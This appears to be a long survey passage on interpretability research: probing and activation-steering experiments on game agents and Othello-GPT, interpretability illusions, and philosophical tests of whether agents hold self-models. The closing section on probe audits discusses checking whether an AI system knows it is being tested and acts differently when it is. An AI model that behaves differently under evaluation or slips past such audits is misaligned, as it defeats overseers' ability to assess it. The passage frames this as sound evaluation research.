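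When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the paths decoded from its activations became more accurate. The agent also solved more levels with this extra time. Both effects developed over the same period of training, as one would expect if the agent used the decoded paths to choose its moves, but this is still a correlation.

### Steering the Sokoban agent

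To test whether the agent uses these paths, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take either a short or a long path to the boxes. Without interference, it takes the short one. At every step, they added the vector that the 1x1 probe had learned for "never" to the activations for the squares on the short path. They also added the vector for stepping onto the first square of the long path to that square's activations, until the agent had stepped there. In another 200 levels, they used the vectors for box pushes to make the agent push a box along a needlessly long route.

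An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of similar length in the same places.

| Edited layer | Long path, probe's vectors | Long path, random vectors | Long push, probe's vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
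| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent had to finish the puzzle, so the edits can't simply have broken the agent. After the edits, the probes also decoded a path along the longer route.

The random vectors changed the agent's path surprisingly often. In layer 3, their average success rate was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points over five repetitions. Success rates can't fall below zero, so a spread that wide means at least one set of random vectors succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Disturbing the activations for the short path can evidently be enough to keep the agent off it, whatever the disturbance represents. The box pushes in layer 3 are better evidence that the content of the vectors matters, because random vectors almost never worked there.

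Bush and colleagues also tried leaving out the "never" vectors. Success fell much more for the agent's own path than for the box pushes. They suggest that the agent finds its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", but plans the pushes differently.

A third set of 200 levels tested whether edits could improve the agent's play. In these levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto the target blocks the way to another box. Without extra time, the agent makes this mistake and fails every level. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box aside, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. Random damage to the network would rarely improve play, so this result is harder to attribute to damage than a detour is. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, the vector for the agent's own step was highly successful,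 but the vector for the push did no better than a random one.

### Othello-GPT and the edited board

The precedent for these experiments is a network trained to predict moves, without any reward. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players alternately place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network never received a board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

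Li and colleagues probed each square for "black", "white" or "empty". Nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified at least 20%, not much better than they did on the untrained network.

To test whether the network uses the decoded board, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a different colour or state for one square. They made this edit at the latest move in the sequence and repeated it in successive layers, because later layers would otherwise partly restore the original board. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted every missing move and every wrong move as an error.

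When scored against the new board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases the new board was one that no legal game could reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so it must have worked out the legal moves from the edited activations. An accidental disturbance would also be very unlikely to produce the right set of moves, which makes the Othello test stricter than a test based on a choice between a short and a long path.

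In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded 75%.

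The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when

$$m = c\,t = 1.$$

If the network stores $m$ and $t$, the colour is their product, $c = m\,t$, which no weighted sum of the two can give. A nonlinear probe can multiply them. The 75% is about what a probe would get by recognising every empty square and guessing the colours. Around 47% of squares hold a disc, and guessing wrong on half of them gives an accuracy of about 76%. ("Mine" refers to whichever player moves next, since the network predicts the moves of both.)

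The new labels also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector in each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. These results are as good as those of the earlier method, which had to search for a suitable change each time.

Even these edits don't show that the network always relies on a complete board. Late in the game, Nanda and colleagues could often decode the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the board in late positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network may have more than one way to find legal moves, so an edit can show that it uses the board without showing that the board is necessary.

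The decoding result, at least, extends beyond one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and report that all of them learned the board layout.

### Moving the goal of a maze agent

Edits can also change where an agent tries to go. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. Its convolutional layers contain channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the image. The researchers found channels that track the cheese and could redirect the agent by changing them. The cheese's location is part of the maze rather than the agent's own state, but the experiment shows that a policy can depend on a spatial signal that researchers can find and move.

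An agent with several goals may encode them all in the same channels. In the game Heist, an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. A small convolutional agent trained on this game used the same channels for all four objects, with different levels of activation. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where it could go straight to any object, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%.

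In a second edit, the researchers set those activations to zero in three of the maze's four arms, and the agent always went into the remaining arm. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the arms where the activations were zeroed, whichever object was there. The activations seem to mark places worth visiting rather than particular keys. Without the shuffling, the result could also have meant that the edit changed which key the agent pursued.

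A probe can also find a different feature from the one intended. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked in *Pong* agents for a direction that encodes how good the current situation is for the player. In some layers, their unsupervised probe instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Adding such a direction to the network's activations might well move the paddle, but this would show that the agent responds to the ball, not that it uses an estimate of how good its situation is.

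### Edits that put the network in an unnatural state

An edit can produce activations that never occur in normal play, and the network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it usually works. When Bush and colleagues added their vectors too weakly, they had no effect on the Sokoban agent, and when they added them too strongly, the success rate fell. They think the strong edits pushed the activations outside their normal range.

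This objection applies to some experiments more than others. Redirecting the Heist agent by changing a single location in a channel usually required a value above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Setting activations to zero stays within the normal range, so it is better evidence of how the agent ordinarily chooses a target. The Othello edits with unreachable boards are deliberately unnatural, but they led to precise and correct predictions, which would be unlikely if the edits had merely disrupted the network.

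### Dormant pathways

Staying within the normal range isn't always enough. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping one direction can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has three units. For an input $x$, the units and the output are

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

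Unit 1 holds the input but doesn't affect the output, like the unit the probe selected in the corridor. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only unit 3 carries the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher swaps in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

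$$0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5.$$

The output is what it would be if the network read the input from units 1 and 2, even though unit 3 still holds 1. The swap changed the dormant unit because the ignored unit's value differed between the two inputs. Replacing both units entirely with their values for an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1, which shows that the first swap created an effect that the two units don't normally have.

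Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, so the other name should come next. They searched one layer for a direction that carries information about the order of the names. Swapping the layer's values along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in another part of the network had an effect of 140.7%, and still 127.5% after the same correction, so it probably does carry the information.

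In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. The three-unit network partly supports Wu and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if its activations are described with a different set of axes, the illusory direction becomes the real carrier of the input and the original carrier becomes part of the illusion. They reply that in a real network, such a change of axes would have to mix separate components. The dispute is therefore partly about whether an explanation should depend on how a network is already divided into components.

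*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that limiting the size of an edit is not a sufficient safeguard. A swap along one direction never moves the activations further than the full difference between the two natural states, yet it can still activate a dormant pathway. The paper compares such swaps with swaps of the whole state. This comparison also needs careful interpretation, because even the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect (140.7%) than swapping the whole state at the same place (123.6%).

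The Sokoban vectors should be less vulnerable to this problem than the direction in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction with a large effect on the output, which favors dormant pathways. Bush and colleagues chose their vectors for how well they predicted the agent's path, and a unit that never varies can't improve a probe's predictions. A stronger test would be to take the activations from a level where the agent chose the long path on its own and insert them into a matching level where it would choose the short one.

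### Position, possession, health and pose

The Sokoban edits are evidence that the network uses its representation of the agent's future path, but the evidence for the agent's current state is much weaker. The closest result for current position is the all-layer swap in the grid-walking language model, which replaced far more than a position signal. The memory transplant between blind agents does not show whether the first agent used its own spatial memory.

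A cleaner experiment would use an agent that has to track its position without a sensor. If researchers shifted the decoded position two metres east and the shift persisted, the agent should stop two metres west of its goal. With a working position sensor, the next reading could undo the edit.

In Heist, the network may use information about which keys the agent has. The agent went for the green key when all the activations in a layer were raised. Raising them resembles what happens after the agent collects a key, so the network may have responded as if the agent already had the blue one. That doesn't explain why the agent went for the red key when the activations were lowered. In capture the flag, Jaderberg and colleagues decoded whether the agent was carrying the flag but didn't edit that signal.

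None of the capture-the-flag, Sokoban, Othello or maze experiments edited a signal for the agent's health. If an agent receives its health as an input, researchers can easily give it a false reading and see whether it retreats or looks for food. Such a reaction would show that the agent responds to health, but it may be using a different copy of the signal from the one a probe decodes deeper in the network. To test the decoded copy, researchers would have to edit it while leaving the input unchanged.

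The same difficulty affects pose, because a policy that receives joint angles directly, like the virtual rodent's, might not respond to changes in a copy of them elsewhere in the network. Merel and colleagues disrupted the rodent's spinning jump by holding some of its network's units constant, but they hadn't chosen those units for encoding a limb's position. For lasting properties of the body, the clearest case is Kumar and colleagues' four-legged robot, whose policy uses an estimate of them because the designers made it an input.

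## Whether a decodable own state is a self-model

An agent may use a signal that describes its own state without representing that state as its own. Researchers disagree about whether such a signal counts as a self-model. Immertreu and colleagues (2025) trained agents in MiniHack, a family of dungeon games, and probed their activations for the agents' position. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, describe the findings as rudimentary forms of a world model and a self-model. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) accepts that the agents may represent where they are, but not that the results show a full self-model.

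### Position without a self

The Atari encoders are the clearest case of a network that encodes the player's position without a self-model. ST-DIM's encoder chooses no actions, yet a linear probe can often recover the coordinates of the player's sprite from it. Researchers chose the label "agent localization", but nothing in the encoder's training distinguishes the player's paddle from the opponent's.

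A trained agent could encode its own sprite in the same way. Suppose a *Pong* network stores the heights of the left and right paddles as (40, 72), and its output layer uses the second number to move the right paddle towards the ball. A probe can recover the height of the agent's paddle, and changing the second number changes what the agent does, which shows that the agent uses it. But no part of the network has to encode that the right paddle is the agent's own, because the output layer is already connected to the number for that paddle.

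A network that uses agent-centred coordinates need not represent the agent at all. For example, a network that stores only "the ball is 12 pixels above the paddle" doesn't need a unit for the paddle itself.

### Perry's shopper

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher Perry describes what is missing in such cases. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

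In a variation on the story, Perry sees himself in a mirror, doesn't recognise himself, and concludes "he is making a mess". This belief is about Perry, but it would make him push his cart faster. Replacing "he" with his name doesn't help, because "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stops only if he also believes that he is John Perry, which brings back the "I". Perry calls words like "I" and "now" essential indexicals, because replacing them with names or descriptions destroys the explanation of what the person does.

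Another of his examples resembles a navigation agent's situation. Two lost campers believe every sentence in the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. Similarly, an agent could have a complete map, including a figure that in fact represents the agent, but be unable to use the map because nothing links that figure to the images the agent receives.

Perry's solution is to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state and will check their own carts, though each believes something about a different person. The same distinction applies if four copies of one network control the four players in capture the flag. If the network encodes "I hold the flag", the same pattern appears in whichever copy's player has the flag, and that player runs home. If it encodes "player 3 holds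 the flag", the same pattern can appear in all four copies at once, but only player 3 should run home, so each copy also needs a signal for which player it controls.

### What decodability lacks

Before asking whether activations represent something as the agent, researchers need to establish that they represent it at all. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

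- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A successful probe meets only the information criterion. To test whether the system uses the information, Harding suggests reducing it in the activations, leaving them otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the system performs worse. The edit has to reduce what every plausible probe can decode, because researchers don't know how the later layers decode the information, and a single probe may do it differently. In the corridor example, erasing only the copy that one probe had found did not change the agent's behaviour.

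The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain failures. Suppose an agent runs just past the flag without touching it, but its signal for "I hold the flag" switches on and the agent heads home. The false signal explains why the agent went home without the flag. The study of the grid-walking language model came close to this kind of explanation when it traced many wrong moves to errors in the decoded map.

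*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions similar to information and use but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success in a particular domain, so a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure. The disagreement matters little for experiments on agents, because an error that carries over into behaviour is good evidence of use under either definition.

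A representation can meet all three criteria even if the network doesn't represent the state as the agent's own. For example, "player 3 holds the flag" can be decodable, affect the agent's actions and sometimes be wrong, whether or not the network encodes that the agent controls player 3.

### The case for a minimal self-representation

An agent-centred code is arguably already a minimal self-representation if the agent uses it. Perry's "I" matters because of what it leads him to do. If "the goal is straight ahead" leads directly to a step forward, the network doesn't need another premise about whose step it is. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) retells Hector-Neri Castañeda's example of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory through an injury. Such a soldier could read about the hero without realising that he was the hero, yet he could still reach for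 a cup in front of him. He could still act from his own position despite having lost most of his knowledge of who he is.

However, this argument also seems to apply to very simple devices. A thermostat switches on the heating in its own room without having to identify the room. Wu and Xiao accept that a thermostat is not a self-monitor, even though it responds to the results of its own actions. They require a self-monitor to have learned the standard it checks itself against, and a thermostat's target is set by a person.

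An agent's environment determines whether it needs more than an agent-centred code. A maze agent that always receives images from the same body never has to work out which body is its own, so it would gain nothing from separately marking a state as its own. In capture the flag, any of the four players can carry a flag or be out of play, and an agent that confuses its own state with its teammate's will act wrongly. The best evidence for a self-model would therefore come from environments where an agent can make this mistake.

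*A Categorical Framework of General Intelligence* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical definition of self-state. If a system observes everyone's state equally well, representing its own state is no different from representing another agent's. Private sensors, such as a person's sense of their own heartbeat, make the two different. In capture the flag, the display of the player's own shield and flag status is such a sensor.

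### Applying a probe for the agent to its teammate

One way to check whether a network marks a state as its own is to train a probe on "I hold the flag" and test it on "my teammate holds the flag". For example, a hypothetical network A could have one unit for "I hold the flag" and one for "my teammate holds the flag", while a hypothetical network B has one unit for "someone on my team holds the flag" and one for "it is me".

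| Situation | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| I hold the flag | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| My teammate holds it | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Neither of us holds it | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Suppose researchers train a linear probe only to distinguish "I hold it" from "neither of us holds it". On network A, the probe learns the weights (1, 0) and outputs 0 both when the teammate has the flag and when neither player does, so it doesn't transfer to telling these two situations apart (AUROC 50%). On network B, a probe with a penalty on large weights learns weights close to (0.5, 0.5). It outputs about 0.5 when the teammate has the flag and 0 when neither player does, so its AUROC is 100%.

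The choice of training data can hide this difference. If the researchers also include moments when the teammate has the flag and label them "no", the probe on network B learns the weights (0, 1) and no longer transfers. So they have to leave those moments out.

Transfer would suggest that the network has a general code for carrying the flag, which it combines with information about who is carrying it. The next step would be to edit that information. In network B, setting the second unit to 1 while the teammate has the flag should make the agent run home as if it were the carrier. Failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, because the unit for the agent's own flag in network A might copy the icon on the screen.

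Jaderberg and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each question about the game. They also found a single unit for the teammate's flag, but this doesn't show whether the codes for the two players share a component. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) decoded the goals of all agents from each agent's hidden state. The agents had to cover different spots, so their goals depended on each other. With three agents and three spots, a probe that reads only the agent's own goal can rule out one spot for a partner and predict the partner's goal correctly half the time instead of a third. A transfer test would have to account for this.

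### Probing for a partner's intent

In the 2026 blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, two agents start at the bottom of a 9 by 7 grid and must reach goals at the top through one of three corridors. Neither is told the other's goal, and they are penalized if they collide. A linear probe on one agent's recurrent state predicted the partner's corridor with a macro F1 of 0.344 at the start, about the level of guessing, and 0.903 by step five.

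The rise shows that the agent gained the information while watching its partner. But by step five the partner may be close to its corridor or already in it, and then its position gives the answer. Probing the raw observation would show how much the agent had inferred beyond what it could see.

Adding the probe's vector for a corridor to the agent's activations slightly changed the probabilities of its immediate actions but didn't redirect it over the following steps. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35. So there is evidence that the agent encodes its partner's intent in a readable form, but not that it uses what the probe found.

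The two agents also shared weights. The author considers this a serious confound because the decodable intent might come from the shared network rather than from observing the partner. For example, an agent might predict its partner by reusing the computation that produces its own moves. The author didn't test whether a probe for the agent's own corridor also works for its partner's corridor, which would help to check this.

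The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) are designed toLearn to decode their internal state from their own emotional expressions, then apply the decoder to a partner's expressions. Training the decoder promoted helpful behaviour. In a grid environment, even an untrained decoder extended the partner's survival, though by less than a trained one. This shows that a code learned from the agent's own case can be useful when applied to others, but not that ordinary game agents develop one.

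### When the controlled body changes

Another test is to change which body the agent controls. A game could have two identical figures, one that the agent controls and one that moves at random, and switch control to the other figure halfway through. After the switch, the output of a probe for "my position" will stay with the first figure if the probe reads a code tied to that figure, but should move to the second if the code depends on control.

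The agent could detect the switch quickly by comparing its commands with the figures' moves. At each step, the random figure has a one-in-four chance of making the commanded move, so after three steps the two figures would be indistinguishable in only one of 64 cases.

The agent would need some training in which the object it controlled varied. In ordinary *Pong*, the agent always controls the same paddle, so "the right paddle" and "my paddle" refer to the same object throughout training. If a code still tracked the right paddle after control switched to the left one, that might only show that the agent had never needed to separate the two. None of the game-agent experiments described above included such a switch. The random assignment of teams in capture the flag comes closest, since it changes which base is the agent's own. The "mine" and "yours" codes in Othello-GPT also switch between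 black and white, but at every move.

Wu and Xiao test something similar with messages instead of bodies. Each of their two agents sees its own private state only at the start of a ten-step game, and both have to act on their own state and their partner's. They communicate with six content tokens and a token for silence. Wu and Xiao call a token $m_i$ indexical if it carries far more information about the sender's state $s_i$ than about the partner's state $s_j$,

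$$I(m_i; s_i) \gg I(m_i; s_j),$$

and if two further conditions hold: its meaning doesn't depend on the context, and communication improves performance. This is weaker than Perry's notion. The receiver can tell who sent a message from the channel it arrives on, so the token only has to mean "state 2", not "I am in state 2".

Their experiment on self-monitoring is closer to Perry's problem. Each agent receives an echo of its last message, which is sometimes corrupted, and Wu and Xiao report that the agents learn to detect when the echo differs from what they intended to send. But the echo has its own input line, so the environment has already marked it as the agent's message. Wu and Xiao therefore added a condition in which both agents' messages arrive in random order in unlabelled slots. To detect a corrupted message, an agent then has to work out which one is its own, for example by comparing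 both with what it remembers sending. In another control, the echo line carries a token that the agent sent in a different episode, which preserves the statistics of the echo but breaks its link to the current message.

### A program that looks for its own paddle

Researchers can also build the search for a self into an agent. Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, present a symbolic program, not a neural network, that plays *Pong* and *Breakout* from the console's 128 bytes of memory. The program starts without information about which byte describes its paddle. It takes the 10% of bytes that change most and measures how much its previous action $a_{n-1}$ helps to predict each byte's next value $w_n$:

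$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(w_n \mid a_{n-1}, w_{n-1})}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}.$$

Suppose the program gives the correct next position of its paddle a probability of one third without knowing the action and 0.9 when it knows the action. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is then about 1.4 bits. The action makes little difference to the prediction for the opponent's paddle, so the PMI there is close to zero. After several thousand steps, the program keeps the bytes whose PMI averages at least 1 bit as part of its self and discards the rest. It then chooses actions that should move its own state towards the one it expects to lead to reward.

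Pivovarov and Shumsky anticipate the objection that this is mere "agent localization" and reply that in such a simple game, finding the part of the input that the agent controls is equivalent to building a self-representation, because nothing else in the input could be the self. The program does more than a position probe, since it identifies its paddle by what it controls and then uses the result. But its criterion is predictability, so a byte that only recorded the last joystick command would also pass. The program also deletes the candidates that fail, so if control later moved to the other paddle, it would have to search again.

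The program lost at *Pong* by an average of 11.5 points, compared with 20.4 for random play and 3 for a human player. In *Breakout* it scored 50, compared with 31 for the human. It therefore beat the human only in *Breakout*, although Pivovarov and Shumsky, who report these scores, say that it outperformed average human play in both games. An earlier version without the search for a self lost at *Pong* by 15.8 points, but other differences between the versions may also have contributed to the improvement.

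### The encoding gap

A network might also use information about its own actions without encoding it in a form that a probe can read. Evan Ye, an independent researcher, calls this the encoding gap. *From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) defines a self-representation as a state variable that meets three conditions. It must be causal, meaning that it improves predictions of what the system itself causes, it must be readable by a linear probe, and it must persist without continued outside training.

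Ye's system is a recurrent network with 192 units that predicts four artificial signals, each made of two waves and some noise. Its action adds to one of the signals. In an early experiment, Ye disconnected the action, and the network's prediction accuracy recovered to 74.8% of its previous level. In a control where the action was random noise with similar statistics, accuracy recovered to only 57.2%. Ye takes this as evidence that the network had implicitly learned which changes it caused.

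In the main experiment, the network acted in bursts. Ye trained it to distinguish "acting now", "acted within the last 50 steps" and "inactive for a long time", then tested a separate linear probe. The probe found only 12.3% of the moments in the "recently acted" category. Adding one input, a running average of the size of past actions, raised this to 56.5%. Ye concludes that a network needs a dedicated channel for information about its own actions before it can represent them explicitly.

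The low recall doesn't show that the information was absent. Suppose one moment in ten is "recently acted" and the activations triple the odds of that category. Its probability is still only 25%, so a probe that always picks the most likely answer will never choose it, and its recall will be zero. A more complex probe found only 1.4% of the "recently acted" moments, which Ye attributes to the probe mostly choosing the most common category. This suggests a badly fitted probe more than missing information.

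The improvement with the extra input is also less surprising than it seems, because the running average almost gives the answer directly, much as a health bar on the screen gives an agent's health. If the average is 1 when the action stops, it falls to $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$ over the next 50 steps.

In another experiment, Ye trained the network to encode whether it was currently acting, rather than whether it had acted recently. Training continued until a classifier reached 95.3% accuracy, or 91.9% in a control where the action didn't depend on the network's state. After the training signal ended, accuracy was 94.9% in the main group and 53.9% in the control. Ye concludes that a self-representation persists only if it is useful for prediction.

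But Ye also froze all the weights at that point, so usefulness for prediction could no longer shape the network. The control's accuracy may have depended on the updates during training. Since the network acts and rests in stretches, a classifier that updates at every step can score well by adapting to the current stretch, and it will fail once the updates stop. Testing both classifiers with frozen weights just before and just after the training signal ends would help separate these explanations.

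Ye's results are weak evidence about game agents. Most come from a single random seed. In most of the experiments, an action affects the signal only immediately, so remembering it doesn't improve predictions. A game agent may need to remember what it did many steps ago, and researchers usually train its recurrent state to carry that information forward. Many game agents, including the blind navigation agents, also receive their previous action as an input. Ye's network also failed to distinguish its own influence from another agent's, detecting less than 3% of the moments when the other had recently acted. The study does illustrate that a system can respond to the effects of its own actions without necessarily storing a readable record of them.

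### What a probe audit could show

Suppose a developer wants an AI system without knowledge of itself and uses probes to check. Decoding the system's position would tell the developer little, because any competent controller is likely to encode its position if its task depends on it. A robot can track where it is in a room without any information about being a trained AI system. The developer would have to probe for that fact, or for related ones such as whether the current episode is a test, and make sure that the probe wasn't just detecting visible differences between tests and ordinary use. Language models pose an extra problem because they can pick up the word "I" as a statistical regularity in human text, which is why Wu and Xiao avoid them. A failed probe wouldn't prove that a system lacks self-knowledge, because the system could act on information about itself that the probe misses,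 as the *Pong* agent did with information about the game. The developer would also need to test behaviour, for example by giving the system evidence that it is in a test and checking whether it acts differently.
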